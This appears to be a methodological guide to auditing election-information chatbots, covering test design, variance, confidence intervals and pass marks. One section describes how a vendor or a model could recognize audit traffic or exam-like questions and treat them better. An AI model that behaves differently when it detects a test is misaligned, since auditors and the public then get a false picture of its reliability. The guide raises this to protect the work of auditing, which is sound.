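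Companies often challenge an audit because it used an API. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported such a test in 2024, a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use the developer model it had tested. Proof News had acknowledged this limitation but pointed out that voters may unknowingly use API models in apps built by other companies.

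Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report on a test of seven chatbots before the 2026 midterms. The Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

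Anthropic replied that because part of the research used an API, some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that a separate internal check had found Claude's API and web responses comparable.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. Claude.ai shows people who ask about registration or polling places a banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Claude's elections data integration*. A test through the API would miss the banner because an API returns only the model's output. But if the model gives a wrong deadline, the answer is still wrong even when the banner links to the right one. Anthropic also said that it had recently updated Claude's instructions on Claude.ai, but that update concerned requests for advice on how to vote, not registration dates.

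The strength of the nonprofit's reply depends on how many answers it compared. If it compared 100 independent answers from each route, with a failure rate near one in three, it would have missed a real gap of ten percentage points about two times in three. The nonprofit could easily have prevented the dispute by publishing each route's failure rate and number of answers next to the headline figure, so that readers could judge the objection for themselves.

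### What to fix and what to randomize

The group's target quantity settles most of the test conditions. It names a person without an account who uses the free web version, so the tier is free and there is no memory. If the target covers a range of conditions, such as every hour of the week, the group should sample them at random. These are reasonable choices for the weekly audit:

| Condition | Rule | What the group does |
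|---|---|---|
| Account | Randomize | Uses no login where the chatbot allows it; otherwise draws from a pool of new free accounts and puts the two repeats on different ones |
| Location | Fix for each question | Connects from the state that the question is about |
| Subscription tier | Fix | Uses the free tier; treats a paid tier as a separate audit |
| Memory | Fix | Turns it off and opens a new chat for every answer |
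| Search | Leave at the default | Records whether the chatbot searched |
| Time of day | Randomize | Spreads the 400 answers over the whole week |

A computer should randomly assign each question an account and a time in advance, using the same procedure every week. If staff asked all the registration questions on Monday from one account and all the polling-place questions on Friday from another, they couldn't tell whether poor answers were due to the topic, the day or the account.

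Location matters because a voter may ask "When do I have to register?" and leave the chatbot to infer the state. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) wrote prompts that named particular states, which is simple but leaves out voters who don't name theirs. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) also controlled where their requests appeared to come from. They audited four search engines and two language models using automated browsers and proxies, which are intermediary computers that hide a request's real location.

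The rule for memory fits the simplest user, who isn't necessarily typical. A group that cares about personalization needs accounts with existing chat histories. The voting group could set up accounts for a few invented voters and build up a different history in each. It should report the results for each account separately unless it knows how common such voters are.

Forcing a chatbot to search the web makes its answers more alike, but the product people use doesn't always search. In its own midterm tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of election prompts and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. The remaining answers come from what the model learned in training, which may predate a new deadline. Voters get those answers too, so an audit should include them when it calculates the failure rate.

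Time and account made little difference in the Stanford study. The hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variation in correctness for every system, and three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8% on the social-bias test, differences that could be due to chance. Randomizing is mainly useful for catching incidents. Grok once ran on obsolete instructions for 16 hours. If 400 answers were spread evenly over such a week, about 38 would fall inside the incident. But even if failures doubled during those hours, the weekly rate would rise only from 10% to about 11%, so the group should also plot its failures by hour.

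Finally, the group should save the full page for every answer, as Wang and colleagues did, so that it can rescore the answers if the rules change. The chat page can contain text that the API leaves out. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health answers, every ChatGPT response from GPT-5.4 opened with a short preamble about the model's approach, and the API responses had none. The group must decide in advance whether a false statement in such a preamble counts.

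### How a vendor could recognize an audit

A company that could identify an auditor's questions could treat them better, for example by sending them to a stronger model. The sources on these audits document no case of a chatbot company doing this, but it would be technically easy because test traffic looks unusual. It may come from a data center, arrive at exact intervals, or show signs of browser automation, and the accounts may be new and share a payment card.

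The subject of an auditor's questions can also reveal the audit. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week were specifically about elections or voting, or about two in every 400. An account that holds 400 conversations in a week, all about voting, plainly does not belong to an ordinary voter. Even if nobody at the company notices, the model may treat a question phrased like an exam item differently from one that a worried voter might type.

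The group can make its queries harder to recognize as tests by using normal home connections, spreading the questions over many sessions, varying the intervals at random and taking its wording from real users. This protects against a crude filter for automated traffic and against a company that expects tests every Monday morning. Imitating ordinary use also avoids some accidental problems. For example, Wang and colleagues had their software type the questions because one website turned long pasted text into a file attachment.

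Disguising the audit does not protect a fixed panel of questions, because the vendor can find their wording in its server logs even if they are sent at random times. Only fresh questions, such as those in the sealed reserve, avoid this problem. Disguise also doesn't help if the model itself reacts to the content of a question.

To test directly for special treatment, the group could ask volunteers to put new questions to the chatbot from their own accounts, and send the same questions through the group's usual setup in the same week. With 200 questions, each asked twice by each route, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.8 points. A gap could also come from the memories and settings that the volunteers' accounts have and the test accounts lack. Finding no gap would rule out only special treatment that had a large effect.

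### Terms of service and rate limits

Wang and colleagues warn that a platform's terms may restrict browser automation even for research, and that anyone repeating their work may face legal or practical barriers. They paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit, and an automation block ended the session. Such barriers also affect which chatbots researchers can audit. In a study of German state elections, AlgorithmWatch reported that restricted access to data had greatly limited its work on chatbots other than Microsoft Copilot.

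Rate limits can also bias the results. A free service may switch a heavy user to a smaller model once a quota runs out, so the last questions of the day could get worse answers than most voters get. Asking the questions in random order spreads this effect over all topics but doesn't remove it, so the group should stay well below the limit. It should also log blocked and unfinished questions separately from refusals, because voters might also get refusals, while a block may be triggered by the auditor's software.

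People can collect the answers by hand, as the research assistants did for Kirgis and colleagues. The voting group needs 400 answers a week from each of four chatbots, and collecting all 1,600 would take about 27 hours at a minute per answer. Working by hand avoids automation, but terms of service may still restrict test accounts or proxies, so the group should take legal advice before it starts. It could also ask each company for permission, which would reduce the legal risk, but the company might then know which accounts to watch.

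## How many prompts to ask and how often to repeat them

The voting group can collect 400 answers a week from each chatbot. It could ask 400 questions once, 200 questions twice or 40 questions ten times. The standard error of the failure rate would be 1.5 percentage points under the first plan, 1.9 under the second and 3.8 under the third, although the number of answers is the same. (As before, the group's figures are invented.)

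### Where the error comes from

Each prompt has its own failure rate. A chatbot might get the date of the general election wrong one time in a thousand, and one county's rules for returning a mail ballot wrong nine times in ten. Between-prompt variance measures how much these rates differ from prompt to prompt. Within-prompt variance measures how much the chatbot varies in whether its repeated answers to the same prompt are wrong. If a chatbot fails a prompt with probability p, the within-prompt variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a prompt it fails half the time and zero for a prompt it always or never fails.

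Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two using a standard result, the law of total variance. Suppose an auditor draws N prompts at random and collects R independent answers to each. Let B be the between-prompt variance and W the average within-prompt variance. The average of R answers to one prompt differs from that prompt's own failure rate by a chance error, which has variance W/R. The prompt's own rate differs from the overall rate too, with variance B. The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to B + W/R. Averaging over N independent prompts divides this sum by N:

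variance of the measured failure rate = B/N + W/(N × R)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. More prompts shrink both terms, but more repeats shrink only the second.

When each answer either passes or fails, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is now the overall failure rate. At 10% the total is 0.09. For the voting group, B is 0.054 and W is 0.036:

| Plan | Between-prompt term | Within-prompt term | Standard error |
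|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, once | 0.000135 | 0.00009 | 1.5 points |
| 200 prompts, twice | 0.00027 | 0.00009 | 1.9 points |
| 100 prompts, four times | 0.00054 | 0.00009 | 2.5 points |
| 40 prompts, ten times | 0.00135 | 0.00009 | 3.8 points |

The within-prompt term never changes because every plan collects 400 answers. All the extra error in the lower rows comes from having fewer prompts.

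### What a repeat is worth

The intraclass correlation is B/(B + W), which for the voting group is 0.054/0.09, or 0.6. A second answer to the same prompt would be as informative as an answer to a new prompt if the correlation were zero, and would add nothing if it were one, because it would always get the same verdict as the first.

The design effect is the factor by which clustered answers inflate the variance, compared with the same number of independent answers:

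design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation

The term "design effect" comes from survey research, and the UN Statistics Division credits it to Kish in 1965. With two answers per prompt, the voting group has a design effect of 1.6, so its 400 answers are equivalent to 250 independent ones. With ten answers per prompt, the design effect is 6.4, and the 400 answers are equivalent to about 63. However many times a prompt is repeated, its answers are equivalent to at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones.

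The textbook standard error formula for independent data doesn't account for the clustering of answers by prompt, so Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and then calculating the standard error from those averages.

Different questions can form clusters, as paraphrases do. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The voting group has the same problem if it asks several questions about each state, because a chatbot that missed a change in Georgia's election law may fail all the Georgia questions. If the group asked four questions per state, and the average results for questions about the same state had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 30% higher and the standard error would rise from 1.9 to 2.2 points.

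### Why the same answers have two standard errors

The group's standard error is 1.9 points for the failure rate on all such questions but only 0.95 for the rate on its own 200. Repeating the audit on those 200 would change only the answers, so the between-prompt term drops out of the variance formula, leaving 0.036/400. Both terms stay when estimating the rate on all such questions.

Many auditors draw their prompts from a long but finite list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a rule for this case, which is to multiply the between-prompt term by 1 − N/L, where N is the number of prompts drawn and L is the length of the list. If the voting group drew its 200 questions from a list of 1,000 and wanted the failure rate for that list, the standard error would be 1.75 points. The factor is zero when the list contains only the 200 questions asked, and it approaches one as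 the list gets longer.

The group can therefore write "the chatbot failed 10% of the time on our 200 questions" with a 95% interval from about 8.1% to 11.9%. If it writes "the chatbot fails on 10% of voting questions", it needs the earlier interval of 6.3% to 13.7%. Most readers will take the first sentence to mean the second, so the group should lead with the wider interval. (Adding and subtracting two standard errors becomes unreliable when failures are few, and small audits need other intervals.)

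### How large the two parts are in practice

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much of the variation in programming results came from differences between problems rather than between repeats. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the coding site LeetCode, five times with each of two prompt templates, and the site's automatic judge marked all 15,840 programs. With the more detailed template, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model solved 80% of the problems either every time or not at all in five attempts. Compared with asking each problem once, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

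Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of treating each model's 495 answers as independent. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99 problems. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring models on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

The voting group's 0.6 is near the bottom of the study's range. That is plausible for a chat product, since most models there ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature usually makes repeated answers vary more. But a correlation from coding problems shouldn't be assumed to hold in a voting audit.

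Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to find the opposite. Across many benchmarks, the variance from repeated answers typically exceeded the variance from the choice of questions. But Wang was measuring gaps between two models that had answered the same questions. Models of similar ability tend to fail the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the variation in difficulty, but not the chance variation in individual answers. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, a gap between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer per question. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers reduces this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

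Repeating questions helps much more when comparing failure rates than when measuring a single one. This includes comparing results from a fixed panel of questions on two dates. If each question's failure rate has stayed the same, asking 200 questions twice on each date measures the change as precisely as asking 400 once.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of repeats needed. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of one, the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the variance within questions (W) is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so W falls to zero but B triples to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, but repeats can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. If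 the chances of being right are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

### When repeats are worth the money

So far, adding new prompts has always been better than repeating old ones, but we have assumed that new prompts are free. In practice, someone has to write each question, find the official answer and check it. Suppose this costs the voting group $20 per prompt, and collecting and scoring each answer costs $0.50.

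Let P be the cost of a prompt and A the cost of an answer. A prompt with R answers costs P + R × A, so a budget of M dollars pays for M/(P + R × A) prompts. Putting this number into the variance formula gives

variance = (B + W/R) × (P + R × A) / M

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One of them, R × B × A, grows with the number of repeats, and the other, W × P/R, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of repeats is

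R = √((P/A) × (W/B))

For the voting group this is √(40 × 0.667), or about five. Here is what $4,200 would buy:

| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 2.10 points |
| 2 | 200 | 1.90 points |
| 5 | 186 | 1.81 points |
| 10 | 168 | 1.85 points |
| 20 | 140 | 2.00 points |

The curve is flat around the optimum, so the group loses little if it guesses the costs wrong. Zhou and colleagues derived the same formula and also found a flat curve. On their data, five runs per problem would be best if preparing a problem cost about 88 times as much as one run. Survey planners make a similar calculation when choosing how many households to interview in each area. The UN Statistics Division describes a cost model for an expenditure survey in Laos that includes a cost per area and a cost per household.

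Five repeats is best for a panel that the group uses once, on one chatbot. The group has four chatbots, so each chatbot's share of the $20 is $5, and the best number of repeats falls to about 2.6. If the group also reuses the panel every week for half a year, the share per audit falls to about 19 cents and the formula gives 0.5. The minimum is one, so the group should ask each question once per audit and spend the rest of its budget on more questions.

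The group asks each question twice anyway because it needs some repeats to measure how much of the variance lies between prompts. It could do this by repeating only part of the panel. If it asked 300 questions once and another 50 twice, it would still collect 400 answers, and its standard error for all such questions would be about 1.6 points instead of 1.9. But preparing the 150 extra questions would add a one-time cost of $3,000.

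### Estimating the split from a pilot

If an auditor asks each question only once, a failure could be a lasting weakness or bad luck. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, shows that no analysis can separate the two without repeated trials. The auditor can run these trials in a pilot study before settling on a design.

Two answers per prompt are enough. Suppose a chatbot answers each of 200 pilot questions twice, and fails 13 questions both times, 14 once and 173 never. That makes 40 failures in 400 answers, or 10%.

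1. The within-prompt variance is half the share of questions with mixed results. Here 14 of 200 is 7%, so W is 0.035.
2. Each question's average is 0, 0.5 or 1. The variance of the 200 averages is 0.073.
3. These averages still contain some chance variation from the answers, equal to W/2. Subtracting 0.0175 leaves a between-prompt variance of about 0.055.
4. The intraclass correlation is 0.055/(0.055 + 0.035), or about 0.61.

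When each question has more than two answers, W is the average over all questions of R/(R − 1) × q(1 − q), where R is the number of answers per question and q is the share of a question's answers that failed. The amount subtracted in step 3 becomes W/R.

Auditors sometimes skip that subtraction. When Wang did so in a comparison of two models, with five answers per question on a mathematics benchmark, the relative error in the estimated between-question variance stayed near 70% even with 2,000 questions. Wang also warns against estimating the within-prompt variance from the spread of total scores across a few runs of the whole test. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, these estimates had about 500 times the variance of estimates made question by question.

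A pilot of 200 questions asked twice would give only a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.8. The design doesn't depend much on the exact value. Across that range, the standard error for 200 questions asked twice rises only from 1.8 to 2.0 points, and the best number of repeats for a single-use panel falls from about eight to about three. Zhou and colleagues estimated the correlation from two or three runs on half of their problems and checked it on the other half. Their estimates were off by about 0.1 on average, and most of that error came from having so few problems. A pilot with 50 voting questions would be too small, since it would typically contain only three questions that failed twice and four that failed once.

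### The part that more prompts don't reduce

The formula has no term for the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer fails. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, added terms for the judge and for the wording of prompts. In one application on safety and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

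For the safety application, three model judges rated 141 answers from four chatbot models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording of their instructions. Differences between the rated answers contributed 20.8%, and variation between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, but would take nine times as many calls. Three judges with five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many calls as the original design.

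The 43.8% is uncertain because three judges are very few for estimating how much judges in general differ. The share also depends on the task. When Messing analyzed a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of judges, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Voting questions fall between these two cases, because a registration deadline is right or wrong, but judges can disagree about whether a vague answer would mislead a voter.

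For example, suppose the average failure rate the voting group measures would vary between judges with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one judge, the group's standard error would rise from 1.9 to 2.8 points. Either quadrupling the panel to 800 questions or keeping the 200 questions and averaging three judges would lower it to 2.2, but using three judges would probably cost much less. Averaging doesn't help with mistakes that all the judges share. The group can correct those only by checking the judges' verdicts against reliable human ones.

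Having the same judge rate an answer again is a poor substitute for adding a second judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same answers ten times each and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among one model's ratings. Ten ratings from one model therefore carried only about as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

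### Right on average or right every time

Suppose chatbot A fails each of the 200 questions one time in ten, while chatbot B always fails the same 20 questions and never fails the others. Both have a failure rate of 10%. Any voter may get a wrong answer from chatbot A, but asking again will usually produce the right one. Chatbot B gives most voters the right answer, but those who ask one of the 20 questions get a wrong answer however often they try.

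The group can distinguish chatbots A and B by measuring consistency, for example as the share of prompts that a chatbot answers correctly every time. If the group asks each question twice, chatbot A gets 81% right both times and chatbot B gets 90%. The chatbot in the running example, with its intraclass correlation of 0.6, gets 86%. Real tasks can differ in the same way. NIST reports that a set of models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with questions about small tables and one about logical fallacies, but answered individual table questions more consistently than fallacy questions.

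Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark around this distinction. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each consisting of an original question and three close variants. The researchers collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models and used them to estimate three rates:

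| Model | One answer is right | Four answers to one question are all right | Four answers to each question in a family are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The last column requires 16 correct answers in a row, so small differences in the first column become large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on whole families. Scores in the last column are still much higher than they would be if failures were independent. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.8% accuracy, would get all 16 right in only 70% of families. It actually does so in 92.4% because its failures are concentrated on a few questions.

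Across the models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model failed all six times, and the other half came from questions that it failed only sometimes. More attempts, or a majority vote among them, could help only with the second kind.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so these rates don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also counted refusals as failures, which made Claude Opus 5.5's result in the last column 4.4 points worse.

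The share of questions answered correctly every time falls as the number of repeats rises, so it can't be interpreted without that number. If the failure rates of the questions in the running example follow a beta distribution (a common statistical model for rates), the share would drop from 86% with two answers per question to about 82% with five and 78% with ten, even though the chatbot is no worse. Two audits can be compared on this measure only if both used the same number of repeats, whereas the average failure rate has the same expected value however many repeats are used.

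Neither measure identifies the questions that a chatbot usually gets wrong. An estimate that a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for Ohio about 30% of the time has a standard error of 10 points, even with 20 repeats of the question. The group could use the weekly panel to find suspicious questions, such as the 13 that failed twice in the pilot, and then ask each of those another 20 times. It should calculate the rates from the new answers alone, because it picked these questions for their earlier failures, some of which will have been due to chance.

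## Putting error bounds on a failure rate and setting a pass mark

Suppose the voting group wants to report on Georgia alone, so it asks one chatbot 20 questions about the state, once each, and gets one wrong answer. The measured failure rate is 5% and the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, but a failure rate can't be negative. With no wrong answers, the interval would run from 0% to 0%, even though 20 correct answers can't prove that the chatbot never fails.

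### Intervals that work near zero

The usual interval, called the normal interval, assumes that the measured rate follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the true rate. This is a good approximation when there are many independent answers and a fair number of failures, but with few failures the distribution is lopsided. The auditor also has to use the measured rate for p in the standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), so a sample that happens to contain too few failures produces an interval that is both too low and too narrow.

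Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They simulated models with known accuracy, gave them tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how many intervals included that accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval did so only 92.5% of the time, averaged over accuracies from 0 to 100%. The interval is less reliable for chatbots that rarely fail. If a chatbot fails 1% of the time, 100 independent answers contain no failures 37% of the time. In those cases the normal interval shrinks to zero and misses the true rate, so overall it contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

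The Wilson interval, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error differently. For each possible true rate, it uses the standard error that this rate would produce, and it keeps every rate within 1.96 of those standard errors of the measurement. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. The middle of the interval is roughly the rate the auditor would get after adding two failures and two passes to the data, so it is never exactly zero.

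The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the probabilities of the possible failure counts directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The percentage is usually higher than 95%, so the interval is wider than necessary.

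| 95% interval, independent answers | 0 failures in 20 | 1 failure in 20 | 40 failures in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 7.4% to 13.3% |
| Exact | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 7.2% to 13.4% |

The choice hardly matters for 400 answers, but it matters a lot for the 20 Georgia questions, because one wrong answer out of 20 is quite compatible with a true failure rate of 20%.

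Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that treats all failure rates as equally plausible before the test. For one failure in 20, the Bayesian interval is 1.2% to 23.8%. They deliberately give no sample size above which the normal interval is safe, because that size depends on the data and the better intervals take no extra effort. An auditor who needs a guaranteed error rate, for example in a legal dispute, should prefer the exact interval.

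### Resampling whole prompts

All three formulas assume independent answers, but the voting group's two answers to the same question tend to fail together. Miller brought clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to model evaluation to deal with this. The bootstrap achieves the same thing by simulation. Take the pilot study in which 13 questions failed twice, 14 failed once and 173 never failed:

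1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep both answers to every question drawn.
2. Calculate the failure rate of this artificial panel.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 rates and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining rates run from about 6.5% to 14%. Resampling the 400 answers individually would break up the pairs and give a range that is too narrow, about 7% to 13%. If questions about the same state also tend to fail together, the group should resample whole states.

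Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, because a formula gives nearly the same answer. The voting group has some reason to use it anyway, because it weights three strata and may want an interval for the share of questions answered correctly both times. The bootstrap handles both, as long as the group resamples within each stratum and reapplies the weights. The method comes from outside AI research. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), on planning the precision of model evaluations, cites a 2008 article on it by the economists Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (a different Miller). For auditors who prefer the formula, *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that turns a table of per-question results into a confidence interval.

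Readers need to know what an auditor resampled. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post, quotes a label that Anthropic put on some benchmark results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". The post criticizes the label for leaving unclear whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. If "within problems" means that the company kept the same problems and resampled only the answers to each, the bars also leave out the variation that comes from which problems it chose. For the voting group, that variation makes up three quarters of the variance. Still, any error bar is better than none, and the post reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran a statistical test.

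The bootstrap also fails in small samples. If no answer failed, every artificial panel has a failure rate of zero, and the interval shrinks to zero width, as the normal interval does. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, the bootstrap and the clustered standard error both gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster had its own success rate achieved the right coverage at every sample size. A simpler approximation is to put the number of equivalent independent answers into the Wilson formula. The group's 400 answers are equivalent to 250 independent ones, which gives an interval from 6.9% to 14.3%.

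### When nothing fails

Suppose a chatbot answers n independent questions and gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

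p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no complications so far. Other confidence levels use a different number in place of 3, such as 4.6 at 99%.

Without the approximation, 59 passes in a row are enough to support the claim "below 5%", because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%, but 58 are just too few. The claim "below 1%" requires 299. These bounds are one-sided, so they put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The two-sided exact interval in the table puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit for zero failures is about 3.7/n.

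The passes have to come from separate questions, drawn at random from the population the claim describes. Suppose the group asks 200 questions twice and sees no failures. Treating the 400 answers as independent gives a bound of 0.75%. Counting only the 200 questions gives 1.5%, which is safer because a sample without failures can't show how strongly failures cluster.

An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later decisions. A chatbot with no failures in 20 questions has an upper bound of about 15%, so ranking by upper bound would place it below a chatbot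 that failed 40 of 400. The second paper recommends using everything already known about the likely rate, which is reasonable for a private decision. In a published audit, the vendor and the auditor may disagree about what is known, so the group should report the plain bound and label it as a bound.

### Failures that a random test misses

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 4% chance of appearing in a random sample of 400. If voters ask a million questions, it misleads about 100 of them. If the failure affects only one question that isn't on the fixed panel, the group won't find it no matter how many weeks it keeps testing.

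*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studies how likely the next answer is to contain a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. The classic Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of answers. Suppose 20 of the voting group's 200 first answers are wrong, and eight kinds of mistake each appear once. The chance that the next answer contains a new kind of mistake is then about 8/200, or 4%. With a failure rate of 10%, about four in ten future failures would be of a kind missing from the group's list.

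A tester can't decide when to stop from the estimate alone, and checking it after every answer raises the chance of stopping on a lucky streak. Li and colleagues solve this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is already below some limit, such as 10%. The gambler wins a little when an answer reveals no new kind of failure and loses more when it does. While the chance is above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the gambler is unlikely to win much. The tester may stop once the stake has grown twentyfold, which keeps the risk of stopping while the chance is still above the limit to at most 5%. Since early tests usually turn up many new failures, the method splits the stake among gamblers who start at different times.

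The researchers tried this on 4,961 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. Drawing sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Coding sessions are longer and more varied than answers about voting, but the figure suggests that a few hundred answers can't reveal all of a chatbot's mistakes.

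The method depends on what counts as a new kind, and it ignores how much harm each kind does. Li and colleagues point out that this second limit applies to all sampling. If an event too rare to detect can do unlimited harm, no number of random tests can bound the expected harm. Auditors who worry about such events need to look for them deliberately, for instance by asking about emergency changes to polling places. They should leave those results out of the failure rate, because the questions aren't a random sample.

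### A pass mark from the factory

An interval gives a range for a failure rate, but a regulator or buyer may need to decide whether to accept or reject a chatbot. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how to make that decision for a batch of factory parts by testing a sample. Their method, acceptance sampling, sets the sample size and the largest number of defects the buyer will accept. The US military adopted similar plans during the Second World War, and its later standard, MIL-STD-105, became the basis of the international standard ISO 2859.

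Every plan carries two risks of error. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a product of a stated good quality, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting one of a stated bad quality. Someone has to choose these two quality levels first. Suppose the voting group regards a failure rate of 1% as good and one of 5% as unacceptable, and wants a producer's risk of at most 5% and a consumer's risk of at most 10%. The smallest plan that meets both limits is to collect 132 independent answers and pass the chatbot if at most three fail.

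With a judge who makes no mistakes, the probability of passing is

Σₖ C(132, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹³²⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 3

where C(132, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers fail. Plotting this probability against the true failure rate p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The middle column below contains points on that curve:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing, 132 questions asked once | Chance of passing, 33 questions asked four times |
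|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 84% |
| 2% | 73% | 66% |
| 3% | 44% | 49% |
| 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 3% |

The plan wrongly rejects a chatbot with a 1% failure rate about 4% of the time and wrongly passes one with a 5% failure rate about 10% of the time. Between those rates, the result is largely luck. The chatbots in the running example, which have a 10% failure rate, would almost never pass.

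Zero-failure tests use fewer questions but often fail good chatbots. Requiring 59 passes out of 59 would reduce the consumer's risk to 5%, but it would also fail a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% 45% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing 299 questions without a failure, a chatbot would need a true failure rate of about one in 2,800.

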